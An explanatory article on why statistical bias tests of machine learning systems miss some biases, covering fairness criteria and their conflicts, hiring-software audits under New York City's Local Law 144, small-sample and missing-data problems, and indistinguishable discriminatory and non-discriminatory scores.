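# Sources of bias in machine learning systems that algorithmic tests cannot detect

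## What a bias test measures

Machine learning systems are computer programs that learn patterns from past records and use them to make predictions about new cases. Lenders use them to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals to select patients for extra care, employers to rank applicants, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Such a system is biased when it puts one group of people at an unjustified disadvantage, for instance by selecting sick patients of one race for extra care less often than equally sick patients of another. The usual way to check for bias is an output test, which statistically compares the system's scores or decisions across groups. Some output tests also use records of what later happened to the people concerned.

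An output test can only compare what is in the data. If doctors often miss a disease in one group, the data will make that group look healthier than it is, and a model that misses sick people in that group can look accurate. Comparing outputs can therefore reveal some biases but not others.

### People, scores and records

Suppose, for example, that a hospital runs an extra-care programme and wants to offer places to the patients who need it. The hospital has a set of features, X, for each patient, such as age, diagnoses and past visits. The group attribute, A, is the characteristic that defines the groups a test compares, such as race, sex or age. The model computes a score, R, from the features, and the hospital flags every patient whose score passes a threshold. The decision, D, is 1 for patients who are flagged and so get an offer, and 0 for the rest.

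Dropping the group attribute from the features still leaves a model with information about it. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that many features, such as visits to a particular website, are each slightly correlated with group membership, and that a model combining enough of them can predict the group quite accurately.

The true outcome and the recorded label are also easy to confuse. The true outcome is what the decision-maker wants to know, here whether a patient needs extra care. The recorded label, written Y in the formulas below, is the outcome as it appears in the data, which engineers use to train and test the model. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe the label as a proxy, a concrete measurement that stands in for an idea nobody can observe directly. A diagnosis stands in for having the disease, and an arrest for having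 committed a crime. A proxy may be poor overall, or good for one group and poor for another.

### The standard comparisons

Suppose the hospital serves two groups of 1,000 patients each. In each group, 300 people need extra care, and for now the records are accurate, so each recorded label matches the true outcome. In each group, the model flags 240 of the 300 who need care and 70 of the 700 who do not.

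Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity or independence, means that the same share of each group receives the favourable decision. For any two groups a and b:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, the model flags 240 + 70 = 310 of 1,000 people in each group, a selection rate of 31%, so the criterion holds.

The impact ratio turns the same comparison into a single number for each group:

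impact ratio of group a = P(D = 1 | A = a) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

Here the ratio is 31/31, or 1. US practice treats a value below 0.8 as a warning. The threshold comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines (EEOC, 1978), under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few applicants. The agency now intends to rescind the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and the proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In New York City, employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias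 audit within the past year, under a rule of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023). The audit must calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, as well as impact ratios against the most selected category, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

Selection rates do not measure whether the right people were selected. If the hospital used the model for the first group and chose 310 people at random from the second, both selection rates would be 31% and the impact ratio would still be 1. But the random selection would include, on average, only 93 of the 300 people in the second group who need care.

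Equal error rates, also called equalized odds or separation, catches this. It requires two equalities:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The upper line compares true positive rates, the share of people with a positive label whom the model flags. The lower line compares false positive rates, the share of people with a negative label whom it flags. When the model is used in both groups, each group has a true positive rate of 240/300 = 80% and a false positive rate of 70/700 = 10%. When the hat is used in the second group, both of that group's rates are about 31%. The more harmful type of error depends on the setting. If a flag brings extra care, the main concern is the people the model misses. In a criminal court, where a flag means "high risk", it is the defendants whom the tool wrongly flags who are harmed.

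Calibration by group starts from the score and looks forward to the outcome. A score is calibrated by group if, for every score value r and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

If a score is calibrated by group, about 60% of patients with a score of 0.6 should need care, whichever group they belong to. Sufficiency, a related criterion, requires only that this share be the same across groups, not that it equal the score. For a yes-or-no decision, the comparable figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have a positive label. In the example, it is 240/310, or 77%, in each group, while 60 of the 690 people without a flag, or 9%, also need care. A score of 0.77 for everyone flagged and 0.09 for everyone else would therefore be calibrated by group, up to rounding.

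Passing a calibration test is weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem. Even without a fairness goal, ordinary training tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated by group, as long as the model can infer group membership from the features. *Classification* illustrates this with an off-the-shelf model trained on US census data to predict income. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, although the training did not require this.

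### Why the criteria conflict

The hospital's model satisfies all the criteria at once because the two groups have the same rate of recorded need, which is a special case. If the second group had 500 people in need instead of 300, and the true and false positive rates stayed at 80% and 10%, the model would flag 400 people who need care and 50 who do not.

| | First group, 300 in need | Second group, 300 in need | Second group, 500 in need |
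|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 310 | 310 | 450 |
| Selection rate | 31% | 31% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged people in need | 77% | 77% | 89% |

A flag now means an 89% chance of need in one group and 77% in the other. The reason lies in a formula that *Classification* uses for its proof. Write p for the share of a group with a positive label, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. Then

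PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and neither is zero, PPV must differ wherever p differs. The model could lower the second group's PPV to 77%, but with TPR still at 80% it would have to flag 23% of the people in that group who do not need care, and the error rates would no longer match. Selection rates also differ. The first group's impact ratio is 31/45, or 0.69, which is well under the warning line even though the model's error rates are the same in both groups.

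*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three fairness conditions together only if the groups have equal rates of positive labels or the model predicts perfectly. The first condition is calibration within groups. The other two are "balance" conditions, which generalise equal error rates by requiring that people with a positive label have the same average score in each group, and that people with a negative label do too. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because a score can approximately meet all three only if the data approximately fit one of those two cases. The theorem applies equally to human judgement and software.

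COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied, also correctly, that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a narrow way around the theorem, which is to calibrate the score by group and equalise error rates only in the yes-or-no classification that follows. Applied to COMPAS, this procedure removed the imbalance in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. But the formula above still applies to the classification, so when error rates are equal and recorded rates differ, a "high risk" label means a different chance of reoffending in each group. Every system therefore fails some criterion when recorded rates differ and prediction is imperfect. A failed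 test is a reason to look further, but it does not establish bias on its own.

### What "detectable" means

A bias is detectable from some data if no unbiased data-generating process could have produced the same data, apart from sampling error. This process is the whole chain of events, decisions and measurements through which people and outcomes came to be recorded, including the model's own decisions. Whether a bias is detectable therefore depends on the kind of data. The definition also assumes that someone has decided what counts as unbiased.

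Suppose an auditor sees only each patient's group and the model's decision, and finds that the model selected 31% of patients in both groups. A model that chose carefully in both groups could produce these rates, but so could one that chose carefully in one group and at random in the other. The auditor cannot tell from this data whether the second group was neglected. Accurate labels showing which patients were in need would reveal the neglect, because a process that treated those patients alike in both groups would not produce true positive rates of 80% and 31%, except by chance. If the labels are wrong for one group, however, they can hide a bias again.

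A larger dataset would not have helped the auditor who had only decisions. *Classification* calls the criteria of the previous pages observational because they are properties of the joint distribution of group, features, score and label, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. With two groups, a yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no label, that distribution consists of eight numbers, which in the hospital are 240, 60, 70 and 630 for each group. A larger sample gives more precise estimates of these numbers, but if a biased and an unbiased process produce the same eight, no calculation on them can tell the two processes apart.

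Sampling error matters a good deal in practice. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicted reoffending among people released on parole in Georgia. When the true gap in selection rates was seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500 showed the gap in the wrong direction. An auditor with such a sample could report that the model slightly disadvantaged white people when it actually disadvantaged Black people. This error comes from a shortage of data, so a larger sample fixes it.

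A bias can also go undetected because nobody looked for it. Under the EEOC guidelines, if a hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, federal agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine its separate stages. There are exceptions, such as when a procedure perpetuates the effects of earlier discrimination. Suppose a CV screen rejects women disproportionately and a later interview round selects enough women to offset this. Calculating selection rates for each stage from the employer's files would reveal the problem, but usually nobody has to do so. A better test can detect this kind of bias, whereas a bias that the data cannot reveal requires another kind of evidence.

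### What an auditor may hold

At minimum, an auditor knows which group each person belongs to and what the system decided. New York's calculation of selection rates requires only this information.

An auditor who has outputs and labels can compute error rates, and can also check calibration if the outputs include scores. For a yes-or-no decision, the auditor needs only the eight totals, not individual files. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals of this kind to examine a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances, and the results served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. Zaccour and colleagues, who describe the case, found that the totals generally remain reliable after the data holder adds random noise to protect privacy, unless the sample is small or the noise is very heavy.

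Features let an auditor compare people who are alike in some respect, or divide groups more finely, but choosing which features to use takes judgement. If an employer discriminates by demanding degrees that a job does not need, comparing only applicants of equal education will hide the discrimination. Individual records can also be hard to get. Two researchers who audited a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement risk tool got theirs through court orders.

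An auditor who is allowed to query the model can submit inputs and read the outputs. A 2016 audit ran police records through PredPol, a system that forecasts where crime will occur, and used a synthetic population to compare the results by race. Querying shows how the model responds to cases that may never have come up in its ordinary use, but it doesn't provide the true outcomes for those cases.

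Records of how the system was built provide a different kind of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the largest AI companies, lists material an auditor might see, including documentation of training and design decisions, logs from deployed systems, and internal papers on who is responsible for what. For a hospital model, the equivalent would be an account of who chose the label, how staff recorded it, and which patients never entered the data. Outsiders rarely see such records. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have to rely on querying a deployed system, while internal teams may see the model's workings and the training pipeline, and companies are restricting access further as they compete.

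Access to a model's internals matters less for measuring a gap between groups than the amount of debate about it suggests. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained auditor models to estimate each classifier's gap in average predictions between two groups. The researchers varied the auditors' access to the classifier's internals, number of queries and size. More queries and larger auditors improved accuracy more than access to internals did, but that access was decisive for a different task, catching a developer who misreports the model's answers.

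Audits need fewer people when auditors can see more detailed outputs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compared auditors who saw only a model's decisions with auditors who also saw its scores or logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. For one model trained on census data, the audit needed an average of 2,349 people with decisions alone and 708 with logits. In an easier case, the figures were 191 and 77.

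Both experiments measure how efficiently an auditor can estimate a quantity already contained in a model's outputs, so they don't address information missing from those outputs. Even full access to a model's internals would not show that the label the model learned from was wrong for one group.

### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag begin with two imaginary colleagues who each see a model produce worse results for women and respond by collecting more data on women. The first colleague's model detects heart attacks and misses more of them in women. It improves when she retrains it with more records of women who had heart attacks. The second colleague's model rates job applicants, using human ratings as the label, and rarely recommends women. More data doesn't change this, because the problem is in the human ratings that the model learns to copy.

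To sort such cases out, Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm by the stage at which they arise:

- Historical bias comes from the world itself and would remain even if engineers measured and sampled it perfectly. Language software trained on decades of news text links "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men.
- Representation bias arises when the data under-represent some of the people, or things, that the system will face. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China.
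- With measurement bias, a feature or label is a poor proxy, or a worse proxy for some groups than for others. Heavier policing of a neighbourhood leads to more arrests for the same amount of crime.
- Aggregation bias results from fitting one model to groups in which the same signs mean different things. A general tool for reading social media may take a local rapper's lyrics for a threat.
- Learning bias comes from choices in training that widen gaps in performance. Compressing a model to save space, for example, tends to preserve what it knows about common cases at the expense of rare ones.
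- Evaluation bias is a fault in the test data. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of face images, so software that failed on them could still score well.
- Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something other than its intended purpose, as when a judge lets a score meant to predict future crime influence the length of a sentence.

Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that their categories overlap, and they chose them to help developers find the right repair. A tester can use the list to ask which of these sources show up in a system's outputs. A shortage of data on one group often raises the error rate for that group, and a test with accurate labels will reveal it. Faulty labels are harder to detect because the test uses the same labels to determine what counts as an error. Deployment bias may lie wholly outside the dataset, in what a judge or a nurse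 does after reading the score.

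## Biases that tests can find but audits often miss

Output tests work well when the labels are accurate and the test data include enough people from every group. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Their study, *Gender Shades*, found gaps in accuracy that appear only when two attributes, such as sex and skin colour, are considered together, as Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) note in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*.

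For example, suppose a test set has 400 photographs, 100 each of light-skinned men, dark-skinned men, light-skinned women and dark-skinned women, and the software gets 1, 5, 5 and 33 of them wrong, respectively. The error rate is 11% overall, 19% for women and 19% for dark-skinned people, but 33% for dark-skinned women. If dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the pictures, as in one of the face collections mentioned earlier, the overall error rate would be about 5% and the software would look much better than it is. Testers can avoid this by using a balanced test set and calculating a separate error rate for each combination of groups.

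Many audits miss bias even though the test set is adequate and the records contain evidence of it. This happens when auditors aggregate the results in a way that hides the bias, or when nobody recorded which group each person belonged to.

### Pooled results

A company that sells hiring software may screen applicants for hundreds of different jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, its results might look like this:

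| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Finance jobs | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| All jobs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

Each type of job falls below the 0.8 warning line, and the total shows no gap at all.

This illustration is based on the largest study yet of hiring software in use, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The study used records from the vendor pymetrics covering about 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks or speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least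 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5.

Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.90, well above the threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

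Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as US guidelines do for a single employer. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the false alarms that hundreds of tests would produce. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of applications from Black people and 15% from Asian people. Stanford HAI's summary gives these two figures as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. Among applicants, 31% of Black people and 19% of Asian people applied to at least one such position. If the tool had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in those positions, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

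Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that the warehouse and finance example is "roughly the pattern we found". In the published figures, though, many positions with small gaps seem to have diluted the large gaps in a minority of positions, more than opposite gaps cancelled each other out. Only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, compared with 82 against Black applicants, and the pooled rates still differ by almost six percentage points. Sorting positions into broad occupations did not help much either, since only architecture and engineering jobs fell below 0.8 as a group.

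The researchers had no way to measure who would do the job well, so these findings don't establish that the models were wrong about that. But the gaps were in the vendor's own records, and grouping the same rows differently was enough to find them.

### People rejected everywhere

Testing each position separately still misses what happens to one person across several employers. Each applicant had a single identifier in the pymetrics records, so Bommasani and colleagues could follow people across applications. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, an outcome the researchers call systemic rejection. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4%, or about 20 people, were recommended for none.

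Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance. The tool rejected 41.8% of applicants on average. If each position rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of those with four applications would be rejected from all of them (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The researchers' baseline is more careful because it uses the actual rejection rate of each position a person applied to. Systemic rejection was more common than this baseline for every number of applications they examined.

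A likely reason is that the evaluations were not really separate. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so every pymetrics employer they applied to in that period used the same results. In 42 cases, different companies even used the same model, so anyone who applied to them would get identical scores.

For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers, not software recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues also had to decide which of the fictitious CVs to treat as coming from the same person.

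The tool would have accepted the people it rejected everywhere if they had applied for certain other jobs. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, everybody passed at least 52. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, but not to everything, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

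An employer that tests only its own records cannot tell which applicants are rejected everywhere, because it doesn't know what happened to them at other employers. The vendor can, but a comparison of groups may still miss the problem, since the people rejected everywhere need not share a race or sex.

Researchers disagree about whether a shared algorithm is to blame for such exclusion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers 100 candidates and 90 firms that each hire one person. Ten people will be left without a job whether the firms share one algorithm or use ninety. Even with a shared algorithm, a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, because the remaining firms choose from a smaller pool. This argument fits a contest for a fixed number of jobs better than it fits the pymetrics screen, where a candidate who scores below 0.5 fails no matter how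 many rivals have dropped out. But it does show that some systemic rejection is unavoidable, so the excess over the baseline matters more than the raw 10% or 4%.

### Biases that cancel within one job

Opposite biases can cancel even in a test of a single position. Suppose a tool selects 60% of white men and Black women, but only 40% of Black men and white women, and all four groups are the same size. It then selects 50% of men, women, white people and Black people, so it passes a test by sex and a test by race, and the bias shows up only in a test that compares all four groups.

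In practice, tests find more adverse impact when they examine combinations of traits, such as race and gender. In the pymetrics data, 1.75% of positions showed adverse impact against women, but 8.5% showed it against Black women. Part of the increase comes from the method. The test compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and dividing people into more groups tends to raise that highest rate.

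Biases can also cancel out across the features a model uses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that its overall selection rates are equal. For instance, a CV screen might deduct points from women for career breaks and add the same number back, on average, for good grades. A woman with a career break and ordinary grades still loses out, even though other women gain.

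Ferrara's proposed test first calculates how much each feature added to or subtracted from a person's score, using a standard method called Shapley values. It then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions alone. If the predictions are more accurate than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently in some way, even if its selection rates match. The auditor needs enough access to the model to calculate the contributions. A positive result also needs interpreting. If men in the sample have more years of experience, the contributions of experience will differ too, and whether that is unfair depends on whether the job needs the experience.

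### Small groups

Splitting the data by position and by combination of groups leaves fewer people in each comparison, so a gap has to be larger before a test can distinguish it from chance.

The usual significance test, which Bommasani and colleagues also used, divides the gap in selection rates by its expected random variation. A gap counts as significant when the result is at least 1.96. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true gap must be larger still, at roughly:

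smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p is the overall selection rate, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84, the extra margin needed for an 80% chance. Suppose an employer selects about half of all applicants and the larger group has 1,000 people.

| Size of smaller group | Gap in the sample that counts as significant | True gap the test finds four times in five |
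|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points | 26 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 points |

If the larger group's selection rate is 50%, the four-fifths threshold for the smaller group is 40%, a gap of ten percentage points. With 30 people in the smaller group, the test would detect a true gap of that size less than one time in five. It would take about 240 people to detect it four times in five. An audit result of "no significant difference" for a group of 30 is therefore very little evidence that no such gap exists.

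Using the 0.8 line without a significance test creates the opposite problem. The sample audit in New York City's rules includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7. Their impact ratio is 0.789, just under the line, but one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

Size-adaptive testing, which Ferrara and colleagues developed, adjusts the standard of evidence to the size of the group. The method counts the people selected and not selected, both in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, it applies an ordinary large-sample test. Otherwise it uses Bayesian statistics. It first treats every combination of selection rates as equally plausible, then updates this with the actual counts, draws many possible pairs of rates from the result, and calculates the gap in each pair. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the result counts as a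 disparity.

An auditor can also use this to work out in advance which groups are too small to test. If a system rejects half of all people, the method reports that a group of ten is disadvantaged only if the system rejects at least nine of them. If the system rejects 90% of everyone, the method cannot report a disadvantage for a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the system rejects all of them.

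Ferrara and colleagues used census and criminal-justice data to compare their method with a fixed rule that flags any gap above ten percentage points. The fixed rule flagged small groups whose gaps could easily have been chance, and for one such group the result changed between random splits of the data. It also missed smaller gaps in large groups, where the evidence was strong. Size-adaptive testing avoids both mistakes, but a very small group will nearly always pass because it has too little data, so an auditor should report the range of plausible gaps as well as the verdict. In a very large group, a gap too small to matter can still be statistically significant.

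### Missing and guessed group data

An audit can compare groups only if someone recorded who belongs to them. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing values, and they expect their figures to understate the problem, partly because some positions had too few applicants of known race to test.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how much missing data could matter. If x people have no recorded group, the most extreme possibilities are that all of them belong to the group in question and the tool selected none of them, or that it selected them all:

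selected / (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

In the city's sample audit, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. The tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, but the calculation leaves them out. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. That assumption is extreme. If Black people instead made up the same share of the unknown group as of the known applicants, they would number about 38. If the tool selected none of them, the ratio would be 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

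When Gerchick and colleagues applied the extreme assumption to real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption, 28% could have been. These figures are worst cases, not estimates of how many tools are biased. Auditors normally know how many people of unknown group the tool selected, and they could narrow the range considerably by reporting that number.

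When records don't list people's groups, auditors can guess them, for instance from names, but wrong guesses tend to hide differences between groups. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 38% of another, a ratio of 0.76, and the groups are the same size. If the auditor misclassifies a random 20% of each group, the apparent rates become 47.6% and 40.4%. The ratio rises to 0.85 and the tool passes. Errors that are not random can raise or lower the ratio. For example, an employer may have made the same wrong guess about someone's group from their name.

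### New York's mandated audit

All of these problems occur together in New York City, which in July 2023 became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a yearly audit by an independent auditor. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates in the city at least ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

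The audit must compare combinations of sex and race as well as each separately, which can expose the kind of cancellation described above. But the rules do not cover age or disability, or require auditors to check whether the tool picks the right people. An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as the 17 Native American women in the sample audit. That sample also pools applicants from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that such pooling hid the gaps at pymetrics. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors may also exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose the exclusion.

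For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers with many applicants interview half of them. Suppose 200 people apply, 100 from each of two groups, and 50 in each group score above the median. The audit's ratio is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 are from one group and 5 from the other, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 5% to 15%, or 0.33.

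The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer may publish an audit with ratios far below 0.8 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Publishing such a result could lead to a lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines, so an employer may be better off skipping the audit.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices. Gerchick and colleagues, who searched until November 2024, found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. These figures do not establish how many employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. If two companies use identical software, only the one that gives the score more weight might need an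 audit. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is withholding one or has none to publish.

The audits that do exist are hard to rely on. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of them, in 44 reports, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In 53%, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, though none of these came from a comparison by sex alone. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, and one of those auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Several employers seemed to have published the same results for the same vendor's tools, so readers could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.

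In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The city had particular trouble when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor a bias audit, according to a statement from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should lead to more published bias audits, but unless the rules change, those audits can still pool different jobs and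 leave out everyone whose group is unknown.

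## Why a gap between groups does not reveal its cause

An auditor cannot tell from a large gap in error rates between groups what caused it, even if she has accurate labels, knows everyone's group, and has enough people in each comparison. The system may be penalising people for belonging to a group, or it may be using a legitimate fact about them, such as income, that differs between groups on average.

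A better test might not reveal the cause of a gap. No calculation on the joint distribution of group, score and label can separate two systems for which that distribution is the same. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) constructed such a pair, in which one system discriminates and the other does not, so no output test can always tell the two kinds of system apart. The same paper proposed equalized odds as a fairness criterion, and this limit applies to that test too.

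### Two systems with identical statistics

Suppose a lender is predicting whether people will repay a loan. To simplify the algebra, Hardt and colleagues code repayment (Y) and group membership (A) as 1 or −1. Y = 1 means that a person repays, and the two groups, A = 1 and A = −1, are equally large.

In Scenario I, repayment depends on group membership. One feature, X₁, is a stand-in for the group, such as the language a person speaks at home. Another, X₂, might be a record of financial activity, which is related to the group only through repayment:

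X₁ = A

P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay))

X₂ = Y + random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1

With these equations, 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. The most accurate score is R* = X₁ + X₂, which adds a point for everyone in the first group and subtracts one for everyone in the second. Two people with the same financial record therefore get scores two points apart because of the language they speak at home. Hardt and colleagues think this looks like "profiling".

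In Scenario II, the groups differ in wealth, X₃, and repayment depends only on wealth:

Given A = a, X₃ is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is a + 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)) and a − 1 otherwise.

P(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2yx))

Here the most accurate score is simply R* = X₃. It ignores group membership, and two equally wealthy people always get the same score.

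The two scenarios give identical joint distributions of label, group and score (Proposition 6.1 of the paper). In Scenario I, 88% of the first group repay and have scores centred on 1 + 1 = 2, while the rest have scores centred on 1 − 1 = 0. In Scenario II, the first group's wealth has the same distribution, centred on 2 with probability 88% and on 0 otherwise. The second group's scores match in the same way, with centres at 0 and −2.

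It remains to check the chance of repayment at each score. In Scenario I, the odds of repayment are exp(2a) from group membership, multiplied by exp(2x₂) from the financial record:

exp(2a) × exp(2x₂) = exp(2(a + x₂)) = exp(2R*)

In Scenario II, the odds are exp(2x₃), which is also exp(2R*). So the distributions are the same, and so is every test result. If the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, an auditor in either scenario will find these figures:

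| | Group A = 1 | Group A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 92% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2% |
| Chance of repayment at a score of 0.5 | 73% | 73% |

Both systems fail a test of equal error rates, and both pass a test of calibration in the sense of sufficiency.

Without knowing which scenario holds, we can't correct the score any more safely than we can judge it. In both scenarios, the best score with equal error rates is R* − A. In Scenario I, this equals X₂, so the correction removes the adjustment for group membership. In Scenario II, it equals X₃ − A, so the correction introduces such an adjustment, and two equally wealthy people from different groups get scores two points apart.

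Giving the auditor the features as well would not help much. Both scenarios are compatible with a dataset containing all three features, in which X₃ = X₁ + X₂. The auditor can't tell from the data whether X₃ causes repayment or is just the sum of the other two. To decide that, the auditor has to know that X₃ records wealth and assume that wealth affects repayment.

One technical objection relies on "faithfulness", an assumption that some methods use to infer causes from correlations. It rules out causal influences that happen to cancel exactly. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) notes that the two scenarios can match only if this assumption fails, but argues that it fails naturally when people design predictors. For example, the best score in Scenario I uses exactly enough information about group membership that none is left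 over.

The argument also assumes that the two systems should be judged differently. Someone who defines fairness as equal error rates will call both unfair, and for them the test works. Someone who thinks a lender may use any accurate predictor, including group membership, will call both fair. The test is inadequate for people who object to only one of the systems, which probably includes most people. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a system's result on their test does not prove it fair or unfair.

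### Gaps caused by differences in risk

A system that applies the same standard to everyone can fail a test of equal error rates. Suppose a court detains defendants whose risk of reoffending is above 25%, and its risk estimates are accurate. Two groups each have 1,000 defendants, some with a 10% risk and some with a 40% risk.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with 10% risk (released) | 800 | 500 |
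| Defendants with 40% risk (detained) | 200 | 500 |
| Defendants who would not reoffend | 840 | 750 |
| Of these, number detained | 120 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 40% |

The court treats people with the same risk identically, but the second group's false positive rate is almost three times as high because more of its members are above the threshold.

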